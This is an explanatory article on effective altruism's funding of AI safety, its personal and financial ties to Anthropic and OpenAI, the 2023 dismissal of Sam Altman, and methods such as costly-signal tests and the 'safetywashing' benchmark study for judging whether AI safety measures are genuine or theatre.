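# Effective altruism and AI safety measures: influence, and the charge of theatre or competitive positioning

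## Effective altruism, its donors and the AI companies

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and then tries to act on them. It formed around 2010 among philosophers in Oxford and charity researchers in the United States, who began by asking which charities save the most lives per dollar. Over the next decade, many adherents came to rank artificial intelligence (AI) among the largest dangers to humanity. Donors from the movement have since paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk, and a few also invested in Anthropic, now a leading AI company, in its first two years.

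These connections have contributed to a long-running dispute. Critics say that a network of effective altruists steers AI laws and product restrictions, and that the resulting safety measures are for show or a way to disadvantage competitors. Defenders answer that the measures reduce real risks and cost their creators money. Both sides cite who funded, employed or married whom, much of which is on the public record.

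### From bed nets to AI

In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond has much the same reason to give money to save a child abroad. Effective altruists adopted this argument and added measurement. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, recommends charities based on trials and cost estimates. Giving What We Can, which started in Oxford in 2009, asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income. According to its Wikipedia entry, Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grant-maker, chooses between causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little others are doing about it) and tractability (how likely a funder is to make progress).

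Applied to AI, the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. Everyone's life counts equally, so the size of a possible harm matters a great deal.
2. AI systems may come to outperform people at most work within a few decades, perhaps much sooner. Such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses them or because they pursue goals their makers never intended.
3. Companies earn more by making systems capable than by making them safe, so an extra dollar or researcher for safety goes further than it would in a crowded field.
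4. A small cut in the probability of an enormous loss can be worth more, in expectation, than a surer but smaller good.

Cutting the chance that eight billion people die by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation, which would beat most charities. This estimate is also the argument's weakest point, because nobody can measure such a small change in the probability of something that has never happened, and a guess ten times too high makes the number of lives saved ten times too high. The donors knew they were making a long-shot bet. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote in *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the public explanation of a large grant, that they would "invest a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact".

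Longtermism, a separate idea that many effective altruists hold, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority today, because most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet. Longtermists have a further reason to fear extinction, since it would also prevent all later generations from existing. But the sum above counts only people alive today, so someone can accept it while caring little about the far future. Many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and have no particular interest in AI.

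AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Effective altruism (EA) supplied much of the field's early money and many of its early recruits, but people also come to it from elsewhere. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern machine learning, began warning of human extinction after careers spent building the technology. EA has no formal membership, so any count of how many safety researchers belong to it depends on who is willing to use the label, and fewer people have been willing since 2022.

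### The main donors

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder by a wide margin. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When it changed its name, it said it had directed more than $4 billion across all causes since its founding (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 alone, including a little over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures.

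A growing share of this funding goes to AI. Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen, said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that she expected the figure to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 the organisation committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. Oehlsen's main reason for scaling up quickly is that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. She also expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use their money.

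The table below compares Coefficient with other funders, using figures from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest that appeared on the movement's online forum in the summer of 2026. The *Bulletin*'s figures are partly guesses from public information, and some money appears in two rows because funders give to one another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient is the organisation's own, which is lower than the *Bulletin*'s estimate of $400 million.

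| Funder | Who or what stands behind it | AI safety giving, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Moskovitz and Tuna, with other donors | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | $35M | $30M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit, formerly the Center for Emerging Risk Research | $30M | $100M |
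| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |

According to the *Bulletin*'s figures, Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the listed money in 2025 and will supply a little over half in 2026, so the field depends somewhat less on one couple's fortune. But a good part of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth rises and falls with the value of an AI company, and that raises a separate conflict of interest.

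Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which began in 2019 and made 89 grants in 2025. His stated priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches. An investor in AI companies who wanted only to protect his holdings would be unlikely to fund work on those priorities.

For most of 2022 the movement had another very large donor in Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had long said he was earning money in order to give it away. His FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with plans to spend at least $100 million that year on the long-term future, including AI. FTX collapsed in November. The fund's staff resigned together, saying they probably could not honour many of the grants they had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.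 A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The field lost his money almost overnight, and the collapse did lasting damage to the movement's reputation.

### The OpenAI grant of 2017

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million for OpenAI, then a non-profit less than two years old, in three yearly payments of $10 million. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, with a board seat for Karnofsky, its executive director, who would oversee safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

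Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to gain the seat, and expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems and basic research. The staff reasoned that a few leading AI research organisations would shape how the technology turned out, and that an outsider could do more by working closely with one of them than by criticising from a distance. They had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on spreading AI widely, because some discoveries might be safer in few hands, but by 2017 they saw no clear disagreement left.

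On the same page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. This is the clearest conflict of interest in this history, and the public knows of it because Open Philanthropy disclosed it. From August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such disclosures with its grants and removed most of the old ones from its website, so readers can infer little about whether the people involved in a later grant were close from the lack of a disclosure.

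Whether the grant achieved its aim is harder to judge. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted under the forum question *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, he described the seat as a way to help with governance at an early and crucial time. He also acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world on balance. If they are right, the movement helped fund some of the harm it was trying to prevent.

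### Anthropic's first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic to study safety on large models of its own. On 28 May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced its first funding round, of $124 million. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, James McClave and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Schmidt does not come from the effective altruism movement.

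The second round, in 2022, raised $580 million for a company of about 40 people. Bankman-Fried led it, and the other investors Anthropic named included his colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. He first invested in this round, a year after the first, though accounts of Anthropic's origins sometimes conflate the two and call him a founding backer. He paid about $500 million for non-voting shares, which the FTX bankruptcy estate later sold to other investors. Anthropic has since raised far larger sums from other investors, and in February 2026 it was valued at $380 billion.

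Tallinn has argued that the early money mattered little to whether Anthropic came to exist, because well-known AI founders have no trouble raising capital and venture investors would have stepped in. He believes the founders preferred investors like him because they did not want the profit motive to weigh heavily on their first plans. He describes his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and he grants that people who ask why he invests in something he fears have a fair point. He also thinks it plausible that sympathetic investors helped Anthropic recruit. If he is right, the money was replaceable, and the investors' main contribution was their endorsement, which reached the safety-minded engineers the new company most needed to hire. Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory, declined a chance to invest partly because he did not want to signal approval or have his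 own judgement drift in the company's favour.

### Family, pledges and a disputed label

The personal ties extend beyond the shared house. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and joined the company in January 2025 to work on safety policy. Christiano later founded the research group from which METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, grew. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a March 2025 post on the EA Forum, lists many more ties. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee, was the 67th, and her former husband, William MacAskill, is one of the movement's founders. Three people from the movement's charities then sat on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors: Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, formerly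 of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity has long received support from GiveWell. Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, joined the trust in June 2025.

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Some accounts say the pledge covers their Anthropic shares, which is nearly the same thing because those shares make up most of their fortunes. The pledge is evidence against the idea that they talk about risk in order to live in luxury. It is much weaker evidence against a commercial motive, because a founder who plans to give the money away still has good reason to want the shares to be worth a lot.

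Anthropic's leaders describe weaker ties to the movement than this record suggests. Daniela Amodei told *WIRED* in 2025 that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and thought it somewhat outdated. Askell said in the same article that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation. Daniela Amodei later made a comparison that fits the facts better, saying that people can overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

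The *WIRED* remarks annoyed people inside the movement most. The forum post called it dishonest to suggest that no strong ties exist. Its author trusted the company less as a result, reasoning that people who are evasive about something so easy to check may be evasive when more is at stake. One reader found the couple's 2017 wedding page, where they said they were "excited about effective altruism" and asked guests to donate to GiveWell's recommended charities. Others thought it was unfair to quote the page.

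An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied in the same thread that the quotations gave a misleading picture, and called the company "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though far less so than a real EA organisation. The employee also said that anyone would find it difficult to deal with a journalist looking for damning quotations. The most likely explanation for the company's distance from the movement is FTX. A reader commenting on *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, a post about people who will only call themselves "EA adjacent", suggested another explanation. Listeners discount a forecast from a declared fan of a baseball team, and people with views on AI don't want theirs discounted in the same way. Both motives are ordinary reputation management, so the company's self-description is unreliable evidence of how much the movement's ideas count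 there.

### From ties to influence

A board seat, a marriage or a large grant lets people make their case early and to the right person, but it does not ensure that they win. OpenAI is the best example. In November 2023, six years after the grant to OpenAI, four of its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with them (the forum post about Anthropic borrows the phrase). Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had links to effective altruism, and much of the technology industry concluded that the movement had attempted a coup. Readers of the forum post still argue about this. One pointed out that the dismissal also needed the vote of Adam D'Angelo, who has no known connection to EA. Another replied that, whatever had started the quarrel, it soon became a referendum on EA and AI safety, and that the board lost its support within the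 company as a result. Altman was back in five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

Shared assumptions probably matter more than access. People who read the same arguments in their twenties, lived together and moved between the same few employers tend to find the same dangers plausible and the same remedies sensible. To outsiders, their agreement can look like coordination even when nobody has given an instruction. The network also contains a good deal of open hostility. One participant in the thread on Anthropic observed that much of the strongest opposition to the company comes from people associated with EA, some of whom think that nobody worried about AI should work there.

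Critics' strongest argument concerns the possible conflict of interest. Another reader in that thread argued that if effective altruists believe their allies hold billions of dollars in one company and will spend the money on their causes, they may go easy on that company, treat its rivals more harshly or tilt policy proposals in its favour. Researchers may hold back criticism because a present or future funder owns shares in the company, even if the funder would never have punished them for it. An outsider may therefore reasonably ask the movement to show that a given proposal is free of this influence, which is hard to do in a technical field that moves fast. The argument gives good grounds for suspicion and for disclosure, even if nobody conspired. But it only describes motives. To establish that effective altruists shaped a particular law or product restriction, and did so for Anthropic's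 benefit, a critic would need evidence of who drafted that measure, who paid for the campaign and which companies lost by it.

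## How to tell a genuine safety measure from a performance

Even a complete record of who drafted a safety measure, who paid for the campaign and which companies lost by it would not show whether the measure makes anyone safer. Critics of AI companies often treat these questions as one and call the same rule both "theatre" and "regulatory capture". The accusations are different, and good evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

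### Theatre, positioning and capture

Safety theatre looks protective but has little or no effect on risk. Competitive positioning means adopting or promoting a measure because it wins a company customers, recruits or goodwill, or burdens its rivals more than itself. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates, often by making it harder for newer or smaller firms to compete.

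The idea of theatre comes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who used "security theater" for measures that make people feel safer without making them safer. His example, quoted in Mother Jones (2009), was the photo-ID check in an office building's lobby. A uniformed guard looks convincing, but nobody has explained how knowing that a visitor owns a photo ID protects anyone. The definition doesn't require bad faith, since the building's manager may believe the check works.

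Schneier's *In Praise of Security Theater* also defends some theatre, on the grounds that it can bring people's sense of safety closer to the facts when they are too afraid, though he added that politicians and corporations usually use it to avoid the hard work. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, a report on a later talk, records an objection from the audience that if the danger grows, people keep the comforting feeling and underestimate the threat. This objection is stronger for AI, because a safeguard that suits one year's models may be inadequate for the next year's.

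The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms want it because the state can keep new competitors out. ProMarket (2021) explained that they usually get their way because a compact group of producers can organise, lobby and finance campaigns more easily than a mass of consumers. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also accepted that regulation may be "thrust upon" an industry. A retrospective in ProMarket faulted his most famous line for claiming too much.

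Bruce Yandle, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection and competition agency, noticed that selfish and sincere people often support the same rule. Baptists, for example, supported limits on alcohol sales on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor when the legal shops were shut. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) extended this observation to regulation in general. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2025) reprinted, Yandle wrote that industry and labour want protection from competition and technological change, and that a well-built rule can provide it while the public sees only a concern for the common good. He later described the theory in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* as "perhaps novel but crude".

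Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists is useful here, even if it is crude. The two groups never have to meet, so a company and a charity backing the same bill is poor evidence of a conspiracy. The theory fits AI less well because it treats bootleggers and Baptists as different people, whereas a founder of an AI company may truly fear a catastrophe and also own shares that a new rule would make more valuable.

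Drug approval rules can benefit an industry's largest firms and still work. Conversable Economist (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and that large established companies can bear the expense far better than small innovators. The rules may still be good for health on balance. A drug company that lobbied for strict trials purely to keep small rivals out could have protected patients anyway.

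AI research itself offers an example of a safety measure that is sincere but close to useless. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and some benchmarks claim to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether they do. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model, then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. Around half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. MT-Bench, a common test of how well a model satisfies human preferences, had a 79 percent correlation with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 67.5 percent between pairs of capability tests.

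A developer can therefore raise many "safety" scores just by building a bigger model. This is true of scores on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement that Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Safetywashing*, had helped to create. He works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit devoted to reducing AI risk, and had no evident reason to flatter AI companies. ETHICS was an honest effort, but it turned out to be a poor measure of whether developers were making models safer than scale alone would.

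Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean passing off gains in capability as gains in safety. They trace it to companies that want to look responsible, researchers who want grants, and a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research. The last can happen without dishonesty. When scores on a safety benchmark correlate strongly with general capability, an improvement would probably have come anyway, so the developer deserves little credit for it. The improvement may still matter, since a more capable model may really be more truthful. Some dangers get worse as models improve. On a test of hazardous biological knowledge, scored so that knowing less counts as safer, the correlation with capability was −87.5 percent.

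### What a costly action reveals

Outsiders can't observe what a company's leaders care about, and leaders who care nothing for risk have an incentive to sound as if they do. The usual remedy is to look for a costly signal, an action that shows sincerity because its downsides would deter an insincere actor. Game Theory 101's *How can highly resolved actors convince others about how much they care about an issue?* uses the example of economic sanctions. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so a government that uses them probably cares about the dispute.

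The same reasoning works for a safety measure. Suppose that the measure costs a firm *c* in lost sales, delay and staff time. If outsiders believe that the firm is sincere, their belief is worth *B* to it in customers, recruits and political goodwill. A sincere firm, meaning one whose leaders want less risk for its own sake, also values the reduction in risk at *v*. An indifferent firm gains *B* − *c* by acting, so it acts only if *B* is greater than *c*. A sincere firm gains *B* + *v* − *c*, so it acts whenever *B* is greater than *c* − *v*. Only the sincere firm acts when

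*c* − *v* < *B* < *c*.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the measure costs 120 and the sincere firm values the reduction in risk at 50. The range then runs from 70 to 120.

| Value of being believed (*B*) | Indifferent firm's gain | Sincere firm's gain | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | −60 | −10 | Neither |
| 100 | −20 | +30 | Only the sincere firm |
| 150 | +30 | +80 | Both |

When *B* is 150, the measure pays for itself and every firm adopts it, sincere or not, so adoption is no evidence of motive. When *B* is 60, even the sincere firm declines, so refusal doesn't prove indifference.

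In the formula, *B* depends on the audience. If people realise that indifferent firms are adopting a measure too, they stop being impressed and *B* falls, perhaps far enough for the measure to become informative again. And *v* depends on what the leaders believe the measure will do. Sincere people will give up a lot for a safeguard that doesn't work if they think it does, so a sacrifice can be evidence of their motives without showing that the safeguard works.

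A promise is different because it mainly hurts the firms that break it. Suppose a firm gains 100 from being believed and loses 200 in trust if it breaks a public pledge. An indifferent firm that sees a 60 percent chance of wanting to break it expects to lose 120, while a sincere firm that sees a 10 percent chance expects to lose 20, so only the sincere firm should make the pledge. But if the public would barely react to a broken pledge, and the penalty were 50, the expected losses would be 30 and 5 and both firms would sign. A pledge with a small penalty therefore doesn't show which firms are sincere, even when its wording is strict.

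A safety measure is rarely conclusive evidence of sincerity, but Bayes' rule shows how much it should change an observer's estimate. Suppose that 50 of 100 firms are sincere and 50 are indifferent, and that 80 percent of the sincere firms and 20 percent of the indifferent ones adopt a costly measure. Then 40 of the 50 adopters are sincere, so seeing a firm adopt the measure should raise the estimated probability that it is sincere from 50 to 80 percent. If the measure is profitable, and 95 percent of sincere firms and 90 percent of indifferent ones adopt it, the probability rises only to 51 percent. A critic who started at 20 percent would reach only 50 percent after seeing the costly measure, so two reasonable people can see a company adopt the same measure and still disagree about its sincerity.

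### Six tests

Nobody outside a company knows its *c*, *B* or *v*, and its leaders may not either. Answers to the following questions can give rough evidence of these values.

1. What did the measure cost its author, after subtracting what the author gained? The evidence is lost contracts, delayed launches and forgone revenue, set against the customers, recruits and investment that followed. What matters is the cost that the leaders expected when they decided, and a later loss may have surprised them. Companies also tend to publicise their sacrifices more than their gains.

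2. Does it burden rivals more than its author? To find out, one needs each company's cost of compliance relative to its revenue, the thresholds that decide who is exempt, and a record of who lobbied for which wording. An unequal burden isn't always suspicious. A rule may weigh most on one company because that company's product is the most dangerous, and large firms carry almost any fixed cost more easily than small ones, whoever wrote the rule.

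3. Does it bind when it hurts? This takes an occasion when keeping the commitment was expensive, and dated copies of its text from before and after. A long unbroken record may only mean that no such occasion has come up. Leaders who drop a commitment aren't necessarily insincere either, because they may have learned that it did nothing to reduce risk.

4. Can outsiders verify it? Good verification needs assessors who can examine the models and internal records, publish what they find and earn their living without the company's approval. It is easy to mistake a check on documents for a check on products. When the Norwegian research institute Simula published *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, its researchers set out to judge how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, and did not evaluate the models themselves. A company can document a weak safeguard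 very well.

5. Does the risk measurably fall? The best evidence compares what people can do with and without the measure in place, for example how far a novice gets with a restricted model and with an unrestricted one. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so researchers measure stand-ins for them, and a stand-in can improve while the danger stays the same. A restriction may also just move the misuse to another company's model.

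6. Would a firm indifferent to risk have done the same? One can look at similar companies that make no special claims about safety, at pressure from customers, insurers and courts, and at internal documents written before the announcement. Close matches are hard to find. Firms also copy one another, so if indifferent rivals adopt a measure after a pioneer has made it normal, the pioneer's sacrifice will look like ordinary business in hindsight.

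These tests bear on different accusations. Whether a measure leaves the company worse off overall, how the company behaves under pressure, and how it compares with an indifferent firm are evidence about motive. The burden on rivals is evidence about regulatory capture, but settling that question also requires knowing how the rule came about. Only the measured effect on risk can show that a measure is theatre, because a company can do well on every test of motive and still have a measure that doesn't work. How far to trust the results of the other tests depends mostly on outside verification.

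### "Decoding Intentions"

The best-known use of costly signals to judge AI companies is in *Decoding Intentions*, a paper published in October 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote the paper. At the time, Toner was also on OpenAI's board, which she had joined the year Karnofsky left it.

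In their summary for CSET, the three describe costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price after backing down. They distinguish four kinds:

- "Tying hands" means making public commitments, such as a promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as large investments in testing facilities.
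- Instalment costs fall due later, as with continuing verification of AI systems.
- Reducible costs come up front but the sender can recover them over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

Most of the paper concerns governments. Dewey Murdick, CSET's director, told Axios (2023) that the authors "were primarily looking at government entities". One of the three case studies covers military AI, and another covers democratic governments' AI policies. The trouble came from the third, which compared OpenAI with Anthropic.

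OpenAI signalled its commitment to safety with the GPT-4 system card, a long technical report on the model's risks and the tests it had gone through. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers had received it well but that it did less to convince a wider audience. They blamed the release of ChatGPT four months earlier. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT as a low-key "research preview" built on a model already in wide use, which is presumably why it saw no need for such detailed testing. ChatGPT's success alarmed competitors, and Google created a "green lane" to get products through internal review faster. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner thought this looked much like the race to the bottom that OpenAI had said it wanted to avoid.

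Anthropic's signal was to hold back its chatbot, Claude. It had an early version before ChatGPT came out, but waited until another company had released something similarly capable. A paper quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* says the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. The paper counts the lost revenue as an instalment cost. It also says Anthropic aimed to promote industry norms, not to recoup the losses through a larger market share, but outsiders could hardly confirm that motive.

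### The paper and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Altman reprimanded Toner for putting the company at risk during an FTC investigation, according to Futurism, which relied on an email that the *New York Times* had seen. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. According to The Decoder's summary of the *New Yorker*'s account, he then spoke to directors individually about replacing her. When the directors compared notes, they concluded that he had misrepresented some of them as favouring her removal. Altman admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone.

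A few weeks later, on 17 November 2023, the board dismissed him. Testimony in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI points to a broader cause than the paper about safety. Toner said that a starting point was an approach from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director (Fortune, 2026). Robertson and Lopatto, who covered the trial for *The Verge*, reported that she attributed the decision to a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candour, and not to any one action.

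Several of the board's complaints were older than the paper. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says Altman told directors in winter 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the committee had approved only one. The board was also surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Toner testified that directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026).

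Sutskever's role is the best evidence against the simple story. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had found Toner's paper a strange thing for her to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that he had at one point supported removing her. Yet he then helped her remove Altman, and he can hardly have done so because he agreed with her about Anthropic. The paper probably mattered little, but Altman's campaign against Toner gave the directors a new example of conduct they already distrusted.

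Under cross-examination, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed his dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety, and that his conduct had not required his removal. Toner herself said soon after leaving the board that its members "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (Fortune, 2023). The jury in the Musk case sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, but the case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its non-profit mission, not whether the board was right to dismiss Altman.

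The episode also tested one of OpenAI's own safety measures, the board's power to fire Altman. He had often told governments that this power should reassure them, and Murdick described it to Axios as a costly signal. The directors used it, but pressure from staff and Microsoft soon reversed their decision. That week's events suggest that the arrangement did not constrain OpenAI when doing so would hurt the company. The directors might have kept the staff's support if they had explained their reasons clearly, so some of the failure may lie with them rather than with the structure.

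### Whether Toner's position matters

Toner had reasons to favour both Anthropic and OpenAI. She had worked at Open Philanthropy, which gave CSET its founding grant and whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. She was also a director of OpenAI, and criticising it made her position on the board less secure. After the dismissal, the board briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, and readers who already suspected her of favouring Anthropic took this as confirmation.

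Her position as an OpenAI director leaves much of the paper unaffected. Readers can work out for themselves whether a promise is credible only if breaking it would hurt whoever made it, and they can look up when ChatGPT and Claude were released. Her position matters more for claims that readers have to take on trust, such as the paper's explanation of why Anthropic waited to release Claude. It is also a reason to ask whether another pair of examples would have made OpenAI look better. It is fair to ask whether publishing such a comparison was compatible with her duties to OpenAI, but the answer has no bearing on whether the comparison was right.

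Dario Amodei said in a 2026 podcast, which NDTV reported, that Anthropic held Claude back because its leaders "were worried that it would kick off an arms race". He added that the company lost its lead in consumer AI by waiting, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. That is a large sacrifice in hindsight, but Anthropic's leaders probably expected to lose much less when they decided to wait, since even OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be. They also had something to gain, because a reputation for restraint helped with hiring.

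A start-up with a promising chatbot, little revenue and no worry about setting off a race would most likely have released it, so Anthropic's delay is fair evidence that its leaders took that danger seriously. The delay is much weaker evidence that waiting made anyone safer, because OpenAI released ChatGPT anyway and the race Anthropic's leaders had feared began within weeks.

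## Donor-funded policy staff in Washington and London

In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation into Open Philanthropy's funding of salaries for AI specialists in Senate offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Later that month President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that a think tank with Open Philanthropy grants had helped draft. Two days later Britain opened a global summit on AI safety, and some of the government's advisers had taken money from the same donors.

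Journalists have since documented the grants and jobs in detail, but have found much less evidence that the money changed the wording of any rule.

### The Horizon fellowships

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit, trains people with expertise in fields such as AI and biotechnology. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, it then helps them find one- or two-year placements in government or at think tanks. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies, so an office short of technical staff can get an expert for free.

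Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said that Horizon's founders ran the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy until they had their own legal entity. He said that even during that period, Open Philanthropy took no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, told Politico that Horizon had become independent, but did not answer when asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

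Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists about $30 million in grants to Horizon from 2022 to 2024. Of that, $11.8 million came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Most of the rest came through charities such as the National Philanthropic Trust, which pass on money from donors not named in the filings. The couple therefore gave at least 39 percent of the listed money, and possibly more through these charities.

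The fellows were well placed to influence AI policy. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had picked Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation with him, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence for work on advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees.

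Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk or direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy was less neutral in a document it last updated in August 2022. It said that the people the fellowship would consider included those who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology, though it also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

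Screening applicants for their beliefs may not have mattered much. In 2023, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues drew on ethnographic research to describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group that shares beliefs, methods and standards of evidence. According to Silva's summary of their work in *Whose Safety?* (2026), its members are committed to preventing catastrophic risks, use their own terminology, have overlapping funders and built the field mainly outside universities. People in such a community tend to hear about the same jobs from the same places, so a fellowship can attract like-minded applicants without asking what they believe.

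Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". Photographs show at least two of them inside a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023. It is harder to establish what they drafted. Heinrich's office said that his fellow worked under senior aides, and Young's office said that his fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan.

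In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp call Heinrich's fellow proof of a direct channel of influence. The fellow joined Heinrich in 2022, before Schumer chose Heinrich for the AI group. This proves access to an important senator, possibly gained with some luck, but Müller and Spielkamp do not identify a provision that the fellow wrote or changed.

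Licensing is the policy most likely to show donor-funded staff serving a donor's financial interest. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would push for licences that only a few companies could obtain, which would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic, so a wish to serve that investment is a poor explanation for his grantees' support for licensing. Congress never passed a licensing requirement.

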